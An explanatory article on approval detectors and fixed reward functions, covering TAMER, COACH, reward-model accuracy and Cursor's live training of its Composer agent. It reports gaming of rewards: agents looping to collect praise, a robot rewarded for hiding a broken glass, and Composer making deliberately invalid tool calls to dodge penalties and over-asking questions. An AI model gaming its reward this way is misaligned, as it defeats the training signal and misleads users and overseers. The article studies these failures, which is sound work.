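# Detecting whether people approve of an AI system's behaviour: fixed evaluation functions and how they fail

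## What an approval detector is and what it is meant to detect

An approval detector is a function that scores an AI system's behaviour based on people's responses to it, such as button presses, star ratings, spoken remarks or facial expressions. Engineers use the scores to train the system, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent and low-scoring behaviour becomes rarer. Nobody can write a complete list of what counts as good behaviour in a kitchen or a hospital, but most people can tell whether they like what a system has just done. A function that reliably detected this reaction would let engineers leave the definition of good behaviour to the people who live with the system.

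### A robot, a button and a camera

A household robot that washes up, tidies and fetches things could get two kinds of feedback from its owner. She carries a remote control with a green button for "good" and a red one for "bad", and the robot has a camera that films her face. The buttons provide explicit feedback, which a person gives in order to evaluate. The camera records implicit feedback, the smiles and frowns that she doesn't intend as an evaluation.

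The camera is there so that the owner doesn't have to press buttons to give feedback. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes button presses and other explicit feedback as mentally demanding and disruptive to the interaction. An owner who presses the buttons regularly in the first week may well have stopped by the fourth, but her face still reacts. Those reactions can be hard to interpret, since a frown may be a response to the robot or to the evening news. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) lists this ambiguity as the weakness of implicit feedback.

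The part of the robot that chooses what to do is the *agent*, and everything outside it is its *environment*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, counts even the robot's own motors and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation is its *policy*, and the *reward* is a single number the agent receives after each action. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, defines *reinforcement learning* as learning which actions to take so as to maximise that number over time. The learner is not told which action is right, so it has to try actions to find out which bring reward, including reward that arrives much later.

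The textbook gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It earns 1 point for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The same chapter suggests that a designer might also subtract points when somebody yells at the robot, which is a crude form of approval detector.

A smile is harder to detect than a yell, so the camera needs a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Human annotators would label thousands of face recordings "pleased" or "displeased", and the program would extrapolate from them to new faces. The household robot combines two kinds of learning. Engineers train the classifier on correct answers, then feed its numerical output to an agent that learns only from that number.

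### From her judgement to its behaviour

Several steps lie between what the robot does and what it learns. On one ordinary evening they might run like this:

1. While the owner is out, the robot washes the dishes, chips a wine glass and puts the glass at the back of the cupboard.
2. She comes home and sees an empty sink and a clean worktop. The glass is out of sight.
3. She judges that the robot has done well. This judgement is her approval.
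4. She presses green and smiles a little, with her mind still on the late train.
5. The receiver logs one press. The camera records two seconds of her face, half of it in shadow.
6. The detector turns the press and the recording into a score.
7. The learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever the robot did before the score arrived. Working out which earlier action a signal refers to is the problem of *credit assignment*, and in this case the algorithm credits the whole evening, hidden glass included.

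The owner reacted honestly, the sensors recorded her reaction, and the detector read it correctly. The robot still became slightly more likely to put broken things where she won't find them, because the error entered at the second step and no later step could remove it.

In symbols, let *x* be what the sensors record and *D* the detector. Then the reward is *r* = *D*(*x*), where *D* maps any possible recording to a real number. For this robot, let *b* be +1 for a green press, −1 for a red press and 0 for none, and let *p* be the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the face shows pleasure. A simple detector would be

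*D*(*b*, *p*) = *b* + 0.5 × (2*p* − 1).

A green press with *p* = 0.7 gives 1.2. The same half-smile without a press gives 0.2, and a probable frown (*p* = 0.3) without a press gives −0.2. The designer chose the factor 0.5, which ensures that a press outweighs any facial expression. The formula has no term for dishes or glasses, so the robot's behaviour affects the score only through the owner's reaction and the sensors' record of it.

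Language models usually learn from a different kind of detector, called a *reward model*, which engineers train on past human judgements to predict how a person would rate something new. The reward model then scores new answers without a person present, but it is still estimating a person's judgement. Most careful measurements of detector quality come from reward models.

### Why a designer would want it fixed

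A detector is *fixed*, or frozen, if it does not change while the system it scores learns and acts. The engineers train the face classifier in the factory, choose the weights and ship the robot. After that, the robot's experience in the kitchen changes its policy but not *D*. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed a similar, larger-scale scheme in which machines learn to recognise human happiness and engineers then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines.

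One advantage of a fixed detector is that engineers can test it in advance. They can run it on ten thousand recorded reactions, count the mistakes, and know that the function running in the owner's home a year later is the one they tested. If the detector kept learning in the home, the count would be out of date within days.

A fixed evaluation function is also attractive because the agent can't change it. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, and the agent must not be able to redefine the task as it likes. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent that learns its reward function while also maximising it has an incentive to influence the human feedback it learns from. In their running example, a child will adopt whichever career the first parent she asks recommends.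 Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If her mother would answer "banker" and her father "doctor", she can get the higher reward by asking her mother, without learning anything about which career is right. A household robot that updated its standards on the word of any family member could similarly choose to ask Grandfather if he approves of everything.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment and lies outside the agent's control. A frozen detector trivially meets this definition, since *D* is the same function whatever the agent does. But the agent can still influence *D*'s output, because its actions help to produce everything that goes into *D*, including the owner's mood and whether she presses the button.

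Freezing a detector also preserves its faults, which is a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues see an advantage in keeping a person in the loop, because the person can correct a faulty reward function once the agent has found a way to exploit it.

### Approval, pleasure, satisfaction, obedience and friendliness

A builder who wants the detector to measure whether the owner is happy with the robot could mean at least five different things. Approval is the owner's judgement that a piece of behaviour is good. Momentary pleasure is a brief pleasant feeling. Lasting satisfaction is her contentment, over months or years, with how things are going. Obedience means the robot does what she asked, whether or not she likes the result. Friendliness means it acts for people's good, whether or not they notice or approve.

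Philosophers also have reason to distinguish happiness from well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that "happiness" in everyday use often means a short-lived feeling of contentment, whereas well-being is what is ultimately good for a person. Even happiness as a state of mind has rival accounts, and the encyclopedia's entry on it describes ones based on pleasure, life satisfaction and emotional condition.

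Any two of the five can come apart in an ordinary home:

| Pair | Case |
|---|---|
| Approval, pleasure | The robot slips, drops a plate and spins on its back. The owner laughs out loud and thinks it a bad piece of work. |
| Approval, satisfaction | It clears out a drawer of old letters. She approves that day and misses the letters for years. |
| Approval, obedience | She tells it to wash a wool jumper at 60 degrees. It does, and she hates the result. |
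| Approval, friendliness | It polishes the worktop with a solvent that leaves a toxic film. She sees the shine and presses green. |
| Pleasure, satisfaction | It brings crisps to the sofa every evening. She enjoys each bowl and by spring is unhappy with how she lives. |
| Pleasure, obedience | It wakes her at five, as she asked, and she feels wretched. |
| Pleasure, friendliness | It brings her the bitter medicine she needs. |
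| Satisfaction, obedience | In a bad hour she orders it to burn her unfinished novel. It keeps the pages, and she is glad ever after. |
| Satisfaction, friendliness | It forges cheerful letters from a daughter who has stopped writing. The owner stays content for life. |
| Obedience, friendliness | A six-year-old orders it to unlock the balcony door, and it does. |

The button comes closest to measuring approval, because the owner presses it after making up her mind. The camera comes closest to measuring momentary pleasure, and in the case of the dropped plate the two give opposite signals. Lasting satisfaction appears long after the score has been used. To check obedience, a detector would need a record of the order, which neither the button press nor the owner's face provides. Friendliness depends on facts that the owner may never learn, such as the film on the worktop. A builder who installs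 an approval detector to make a robot friendly is therefore assuming that what people approve of and what is good for them coincide often enough.

How bad that bet is depends partly on one's theory of well-being. A hedonist, who holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, could say that the forged letters do the owner no harm and that a camera tracking her feelings over a lifetime would be tracking the right thing. The standard reply is a thought experiment about a machine that supplies any pleasant experience one likes. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that hedonism implies plugging in would improve one's life, yet most people recoil because they want to do things, not merely have the experience of doing them. Desire theories of well-being hold that a desire must actually be fulfilled, whatever that feels like. On such a view, the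 owner wanted her daughter to write, her daughter didn't, and looking happy doesn't make up for that. The solvent is an easier case because, if it makes her ill in ten years' time, a hedonist would also count that as a harm, so the green press was wrong on either theory.

Obedience is also an imperfect target, although it looks safer because orders are explicit. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the human's order. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person prefers. If the person sometimes gives orders that go against her own preferences, the second robot can serve her better, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the paper's model, the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. This result assumes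 that the robot correctly represents human preferences and errors. The paper also shows that a robot that fails to represent something the person cares about obeys less than it should, and can serve her worse than one that always obeys. It therefore recommends erring on the side of obedience for now.

An AI system can also decline an order in ways that are more useful than a flat refusal. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that may refuse commands, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift it and risk dropping it, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response on qualities including appropriateness, safety and trust. These ratings are themselves approval signals, and they may or may not favour the response that keeps everyone unhurt.

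### Errors, and why a good test result is not enough

If the builder has settled on approval, the detector can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a high score for behaviour the person disapproves of, such as the dropped plate that made her laugh. A *false negative* is a low score for behaviour she approves of, perhaps because she was squinting at a recipe when the robot brought the right pan. A detector that makes 30 false positives and 20 false negatives on 1,000 recorded reactions is 95 per cent accurate.

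That figure holds for reactions like those in the test. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in a detector's training data and those that arise in use. For example, the recordings may come from a bright studio when the kitchen is dim, or the annotators may have marked the faces of young adults when the owner is eighty. The agent's own learning also causes a shift, because changes to its policy change the behaviour that people react to.

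Suppose the robot could settle into any of 1,000 evening routines, of which the owner would approve 100 and disapprove 900, and the detector's only mistake is to give high scores to 9 of the bad ones. On routines drawn at random, it is right more than 99 per cent of the time. But the agent repeats what scores best, and people may laugh harder when the robot drops a plate than they smile when it cleans one. If one of the 9 bad routines outscores all of the 100 good ones and the robot happens to try it, training can fix on that routine. The robot then performs it every evening, and the detector is wrong every evening, even though *D* has not changed. The harder a system searches for high scores, the worse this can get, a problem called overoptimisation.

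A reward model's accuracy usually means how often it ranks a pair of answers in the same order as the true preference would. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured on a benchmark's ready-made answers can mislead, because during training the reward model scores only answers that the current policy produces.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate reward models produce larger improvements in the language models trained with them. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true quality of the answers. Accuracy predicted improvement only weakly. The correlation was usually stronger with accuracy measures that ignore harmless mistakes, but even then it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The exact numbers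 deserve some caution because the stand-in is itself a fallible detector, though the pattern also appeared with a different stand-in.

Their explanation bears directly on the two kinds of error. In the simplest case they analyse, training pushes an action up or down in proportion to

(probability of the action) × (its score − the current average score).

When a detector scores an action too low, the score falls below the average, so training makes the action less likely. This does little harm unless the action was the best one available. An action scored too high becomes more likely. Some wrongly low scores, or false negatives, even help. In one simulation, the best output has a true value of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. If the mediocre output is common at the start and the best one rare, the policy first learns to produce mostly the mediocre output and keeps doing so for a long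 time. A detector that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 gets the policy to the best one sooner, even though the error lowers the detector's accuracy.

However, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted results in best-of-N sampling, where a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This sampling doesn't change the policy, so the detector scores only answers the system would have written anyway. When the reward model was used to train a policy, the outcome also depended on whether the two came from the same family of models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap". It reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicts that quality considerably better than other benchmarks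 do. Better tests are evidently possible. But if Shang and colleagues are right that the damage an error does depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm, then testing a fixed detector in advance requires testing it with the agent it will train, on the behaviour that agent comes to produce.

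## Button presses as a training signal

The simplest approval detector has two buttons and no camera. A green press scores +1, a red press −1 and no press 0, so the household robot's formula simplifies to *D*(*b*) = *b*. This detector needs no classifier that might misread a face, and the receiver is unlikely to confuse green with red. But the designer still has to decide which action a press refers to and what silence means. It is also a bad idea to have the robot collect as many green presses as it can, although that may seem to be the button's purpose.

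### TAMER: predicting the next press

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. The agent learns to predict these presses, then takes the action for which it predicts the highest reward.

Write *H*(*s*, *a*) for the reward the trainer would give for action *a* in situation *s*, and *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) for the agent's estimate of it. In the 2009 experiments the estimate was a weighted sum, *Ĥ* = *w* · *f*, where *f* is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and *w* is a list of weights that the agent learns. At every time step the agent goes through the same routine:

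1. It adds up any presses since the last step to get a number *h*.
2. If *h* is zero, it leaves its estimate alone and goes straight to step 5. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped because she is satisfied.
3. Otherwise it works out how likely each recent action is to be the one she meant. This probability is the action's *credit*.
4. It predicts the reward for the credit-weighted mix of recent actions, compares the prediction with *h*, and adjusts *w* to shrink the difference.
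5. It predicts the reward for every action now open to it and takes the one with the highest prediction.

The estimate *Ĥ* is a small reward model that TAMER keeps fitting while the agent acts. Once the trainer stops pressing buttons, the agent continues with its last estimate, so this detector becomes fixed in practice.

Step 3 is only needed when actions come quickly. In the computer game Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a press could go to the latest placement. The other test was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb one. A new action started about every 0.15 seconds, and nobody reacts that fast. Drawing on a study of human response times, Knox and Stone assumed that a press never comes less than 0.2 seconds after whatever prompted it. They described the trainer's delay by a probability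 density *g*(*x*), where *x* is the time between the action and the press. If an action began *t*₂ seconds before the press and ended *t*₁ seconds before it, its credit is

*c* = ∫ *g*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *t*₁ to *t*₂.

The credits of all recent actions add up to 1.

### One press, three actions

Suppose the household robot is carrying a tea tray and changes its action every 0.3 seconds. It speeds up, turns towards the sofa and slows down, and then the owner presses green. Her delay is under 0.3 seconds with probability 0.2, between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds with probability 0.5, and between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds with probability 0.3. Each action has its own weight, starting at zero, and the step size, which sets how far one press can move the weights, is 0.1.

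| Action | Credit | Weight after one press | Weight after a second press like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down (latest) | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Turns towards the sofa | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.098 |
| Speeds up (earliest) | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.059 |

At the first press the robot predicts 0 and receives 1, so the error is 1. Each weight changes by step size × error × credit, so the weight for turning rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the same sequence then gets another press, the prediction is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.038. The error is now 0.962, and the weights rise by slightly less than before.

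The owner may have liked the burst of speed instead, in which case the robot has given most of her praise to the wrong action, the turn. Knox and Stone concede that their assumption of one target per press will sometimes be wrong, but they expect little harm because the credit is spread across the actions in the window. That is reasonable if the robot's behaviour varies, because the action she likes will keep appearing in the window while the actions around it change, and its weight will grow larger than theirs. But if the robot always speeds up before it turns, it cannot learn which of the two she likes, however many times she presses the button.

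*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), a study that recorded trainers' faces as well as their key presses, describes a later version of TAMER that fits the same press by giving each action a separate target, here 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the owner pressed twice, the credits from the two presses would be added together. Under endless identical presses, the robot's weights would settle at those targets, whereas the 2009 rule would take them to about 0.53, 1.32 and 0.79. The order is the same, so in this case the robot would behave the same way, but the numerical meaning of even a +1 button press depends on which fitting rule someone chooses.

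TAMER let people teach agents quickly. Nine people trained Tetris agents, and after two practice runs their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. The best rival in the comparison was clearing 5 by then, although its developers had rejected an unstable version that reached about 42. Over thousands of games, other learning methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines per game, far more than the human-trained agents did. In Mountain Car, agents trained by nineteen people beat, on average, a standard learning algorithm tuned for a fast start. They also beat one tuned for the longer run, but only for the first five attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

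### Praise that leads in circles

A TAMER agent looks only one step ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward over time, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1 a reward in an hour counts as much as one now. One obvious way to use the owner's button presses is to treat them as the rewards in this formula and let the robot plan ahead.

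Suppose she wants the robot to carry a cup to the sofa, four steps away. She gives +1 for each step towards it, so finishing earns 4 and ends the task. If the robot instead steps forward and then back, she gives +1 for the forward step and −0.5 for the backward one, so each two-step loop earns 0.5. Nine loops earn 4.5, which is more than the robot would get for delivering the cup, even though each of her presses fairly judged the step it followed.

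The discount factor determines whether looping is worth more than finishing. At γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 3.94 and looping for ever about 25. At γ = 0.5, finishing is worth 1.88 and looping only 1. A TAMER agent has γ = 0, so it compares only the immediate rewards, +1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, and walks to the sofa.

The loop yields a net reward because the owner praises more strongly than she scolds, and most people seem to do the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, by Knox and Stone, cites experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, when the agent usually performs worst. Knox and Stone also totalled the rewards and punishments in their own records of 46 people who had trained Tetris and Mountain Car agents, and 45 had given more reward than punishment.

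They then tested how this bias affects a learner that plans ahead. They had nineteen fitted models from the Mountain Car sessions, one per trainer, each predicting how that person would reward any action. They froze the models and used each as the reward function for a new agent, which practised for 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps, and repeated this for discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. All nineteen models led to the worst possible result at γ = 1, a car that never reached the top in time, and eighteen did at γ = 0.99.

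For every trainer model, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per attempt than the agent with γ = 0, so it was succeeding by the measure it was trained on. The researchers watched the agents from five of the models, and all five were driving in circuits. Many agents had climbed the hill for a while before they found the circuit and fell to the worst score, so an engineer who tested one of these frozen detectors early in training could have missed the failure.

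Knox and Stone themselves raise the objection that the presses came from people training a one-step agent. If the trainers had faced an agent that went round in circles to collect praise, they might have stopped praising it.

### What people mean by a reward

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested that possibility directly. People who reward a learner might be setting up incentives, as an employer does with a bonus, assuming that the learner will earn as much as it can. Or they might be communicating, so that a biscuit means "yes, that was the right move". Only a teacher who thinks in incentives has a reason to avoid rewarding loops, in which the learner repeats the same actions to collect more reward.

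The learner was a virtual dog on a grid of nine squares. It had to walk from the bottom left corner up the left edge and along the top to a house in the top right, keeping out of a garden that filled the other four squares. In the first experiment, 39 online participants judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. They also said whether a dog would welcome mixed sequences, such as two scoldings followed by two praises. The researchers could therefore count a loop through the garden only when the participant's own answers implied that the dog would gain more than it lost.

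Of the 39 participants, 36 produced at least one loop that gave the dog net positive reward. A six-step circuit that cut back through the garden to the start earned an average of 1.20, compared with 1 for the top of the slider. Participants produced loops for different reasons. One group of fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another sixteen rewarded almost any move onto a path square, even in the wrong direction, so their dogs could have kept collecting reward by pacing up and down the path.

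People may start out generous and become stricter later. Ho and colleagues tested this by programming a single dog's improvement in advance and having participants teach it. Rewards for the intermediate steps did shrink. After seven days of perfect performance, the six-step circuit no longer earned significantly more than zero, but the correct steps along the path still earned about 0.4 each. A reward-maximising dog would have had plenty of time to discover the loops before then.

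In the third set of experiments, the dogs actually learned. In the first of these, 180 people each trained one of six algorithms over ten game days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two treated each reward or punishment as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. All six learned to keep to the path, but only the two evidence-based learners reliably went into the house. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside and collect rewards. Simulated teachers who gave rewards mainly for reaching the house could train every reward maximiser in the time allowed, but the human teachers didn't cut their rewards when a dog exploited them. Another 180 participants, whose dogs never made random moves, did no better with the reward maximisers.

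This largely answers the objection about adaptation. But the sessions were short, and the participants were crowd workers training a cartoon dog. An owner who lived for months with a robot that kept moving back and forth to earn compliments might work out what it was doing. People also seem to look for a message in the punishments they receive. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing. It is natural for an owner to expect a robot to understand what she means, as a person would.

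A one-step learner avoids the loops, but it learns a route and not the goal. If somebody leaves a chair between the kitchen and the sofa, a robot that has learned only "forward is good here" walks into it, whereas a robot that valued getting the cup to the sofa could plan a way round. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried to recover this advantage by changing the task so that it never ends. When the agent reaches the goal, it starts again and later rewards still count, so finishing no longer cuts off the praise. In the cup example, carrying one cup after another would earn an average of 1 per step if the trip back to the kitchen were not counted, compared with 0.25 for looping.

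The change reduced the problem and in some tasks removed it. Knox and Stone describe the result as the first success in learning from human reward while looking well ahead. However, the algorithm they used recalculated the value of every situation at once, which is feasible only in small tasks. A large task would probably require an algorithm that mostly updates situations near the agent's current one, and when they used one, the surplus of praise caused trouble again.

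### When the presses stop

People also press less as training goes on. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game and said they didn't think they could make the agent any better. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern across several TAMER studies, in which trainers gave a lot of feedback early on and very little later.

A detector that scores silence as 0 therefore can't distinguish an owner who may have given up on a bad robot from one who may have nothing to add about a good one. If the robot was getting +1 for clearing the table in March and gets 0 for it in May, an algorithm that treats these numbers as ratings of the behaviour will register a decline, even though the owner has come to rely on it. TAMER avoids this by learning nothing from silence. Loftin and colleagues treated silence as evidence, since some trainers stay quiet when the agent is right and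 others when it is wrong. Li and colleagues report that this approach learned faster than ones that treat feedback as a plain number.

An agent can also get more presses by behaving badly. In another experiment that Li and colleagues describe, Knox and others had an agent deliberately behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agents ended up performing worse. For this reason, designers should not train a robot to value the number of presses it gets.

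Fatigue explains some of the drop in button presses. But a trainer may also press less because she compares each action with what the agent usually does, and the agent now usually behaves well.

### COACH: better or worse than before

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that this happens even when fatigue can't be the reason. They told online participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing some forbidden squares. The dog then behaved as described twice. On the third attempt, every dog avoided the forbidden squares but took the same detour, and participants rated each move on a scale from −50 to 50.

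People who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that third attempt an average of +9.8, while those who had seen the alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. Individual answers varied a lot, but the first group's differed significantly from the other two groups'. A reward model fitted to the first group's ratings and then frozen would give a good score to a step that the other groups punished.

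The mathematical counterpart of such a judgement is the *advantage*:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*Q* is the expected total reward if the agent takes action *a* now and then follows its current policy. *V* is the expected total if it follows its current policy from the start. Suppose that leaving the dishes is worth 0 to the owner, rinsing them 5 and washing them properly 10. For a robot that nearly always leaves them, rinsing has an advantage of about +5. For one that nearly always washes them, rinsing has an advantage of about −5 and washing about 0. If the owner's presses follow the advantage, she will praise the robot for rinsing in the first week and scold it for rinsing in the fourth, when she will hardly react to a proper wash.

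MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It lets each press change the policy directly:

Δ*θ* = *α* × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

Here *θ* stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, *α* for the step size and *f* for the feedback. π(*s*, *a*) is the current probability of the action, and its gradient ∇π is the direction to move *θ* to make the action more likely. Dividing by π compensates for common actions getting feedback more often. The training formula of Shang and colleagues subtracts the average score, whereas in COACH the person giving feedback has to do that subtraction.

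For example, if the robot can either rinse the dishes or leave them, and rinses with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), the rule for a press after a rinse simplifies to Δ*θ* = *α* × *f* × (1 − π). With *α* = 0.5 and a 20 per cent chance of rinsing, a press of +1 raises the chance to about 27 per cent, and a press of −1 lowers it to about 14 per cent. Without a press, the chance stays the same, so the owner can stop giving feedback without undoing her work.

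To allow for people's reaction time, COACH attaches each press to what the agent was doing a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of older decisions, called an *eligibility trace*, so that one press can reinforce a longer stretch of behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. Feedback of +1, +4 or −1 came from a games controller. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills.

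In one of their demonstrations, praise acted as a punishment. Using TAMER, they taught the robot to stay put when it saw a ball by giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large total. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove off. One press was far below the total that TAMER had learned to predict for staying, so the algorithm lowered that estimate until it fell below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any positive press makes staying more likely.

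The robot trials are weaker evidence than the experiment with the virtual dogs, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm worked. People's feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. If it did, praise for a perfectly learned step would fade to nothing, but in the experiments by Ho and colleagues it was still clearly positive after a week of perfect days. People apparently judge partly by improvement and partly by whether the step was right.

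That mixture matters because the guarantee behind COACH depends on what the presses mean. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the algorithm settles on a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage or *Q* itself. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined three things a trainer might be reporting: whether the action was the right one, how good its immediate result was, or its advantage. They found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under all three. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges under each.

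No such proof exists for the owner's reaction time, which the designer still has to estimate. The original COACH robot used a delay of 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combined COACH with a neural network, used a delay of just over a second to suit its own task and trainers. If a robot left the factory set to the shorter delay and went to a home that needed the longer one, it would credit the owner's presses to whatever it did most of a second after the behaviour the owner was judging.

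## Ratings, edits and complaints as signals in products

Most people who use a commercial AI product are just trying to get something done, unlike someone training a robot with two buttons, who knows she is training it. The company collects users' reactions, such as a suggestion they accepted, an edit they undid or an angry message, and engineers write rules that turn these reactions into scores. With millions of users, it hardly matters if one of them gets tired of giving feedback, but a loophole in the rules is a serious problem because the system gets millions of chances to find it by accident.

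### Cursor: edits that stay and edits that never happen

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, Composer, that reads a programmer's files, changes them and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains Composer on its customers' behaviour. One round takes about five hours:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
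2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of coding tests to catch any serious decline.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version and the next round begins.

The speed matters because people's reactions to last week's model don't reliably predict their reactions to this week's. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old reactions would also make it easier to strengthen a behaviour past the point where it helps.

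The post doesn't give the full reward formula, but part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes. The reported results show what Cursor wants to improve. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the outcomes, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. The size of these gains is hard to judge without the underlying rates or margins of error. An edit that stays is probably better evidence than a thumbs-up, since the programmer has had time to run the code.

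Cursor had first used the method on Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next change as she types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its rule: +0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If she would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

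Tab therefore does best by making no suggestion when *p* is below 25%. The real rule also depends on factors such as the suggestion's length. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, total acceptances hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while unwanted suggestions fell by at least a fifth, which helps users who are trying to concentrate.

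The designer still has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation that records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed the Tab key within ten seconds, even if the programmer has only stopped to answer the phone.

A score of zero for doing nothing suits autocomplete, where making no suggestion is often the best choice. In Composer, outcomes that carried no penalty led to two failures.

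The first involved tool calls, the instructions with which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. The model doesn't have to plan this. Suppose that on some hard type of task it makes a real attempt 90% of the time and an invalid call 10% of the time. Real attempts get a reward of +1 when they work, which is one time in five, and −1 otherwise, so they average −0.6. An algorithm that compares this with a higher average across all tasks will make real attempts less likely. The discarded examples have no direct effect on training, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so invalid calls become more common.

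Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the invented case, trying would again be the better option if a broken call scored −1. TAMER also learned nothing from steps without feedback, but its trainer decided when to withhold it, whereas Composer could avoid feedback by making a broken call.

In the second failure, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

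Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users notice the cheating, so each exploit becomes a bug report. That seems right for exploits that annoy people, but a clarifying question looks conscientious, and a user who gets one can't tell that the model now asks everybody.

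Composer 2, a later model, needed similar repairs in its simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as unfinished to-do items. The engineers also watched for odd habits, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments. They occasionally added a reward in response, so the detector stayed fixed only until someone noticed another problem.

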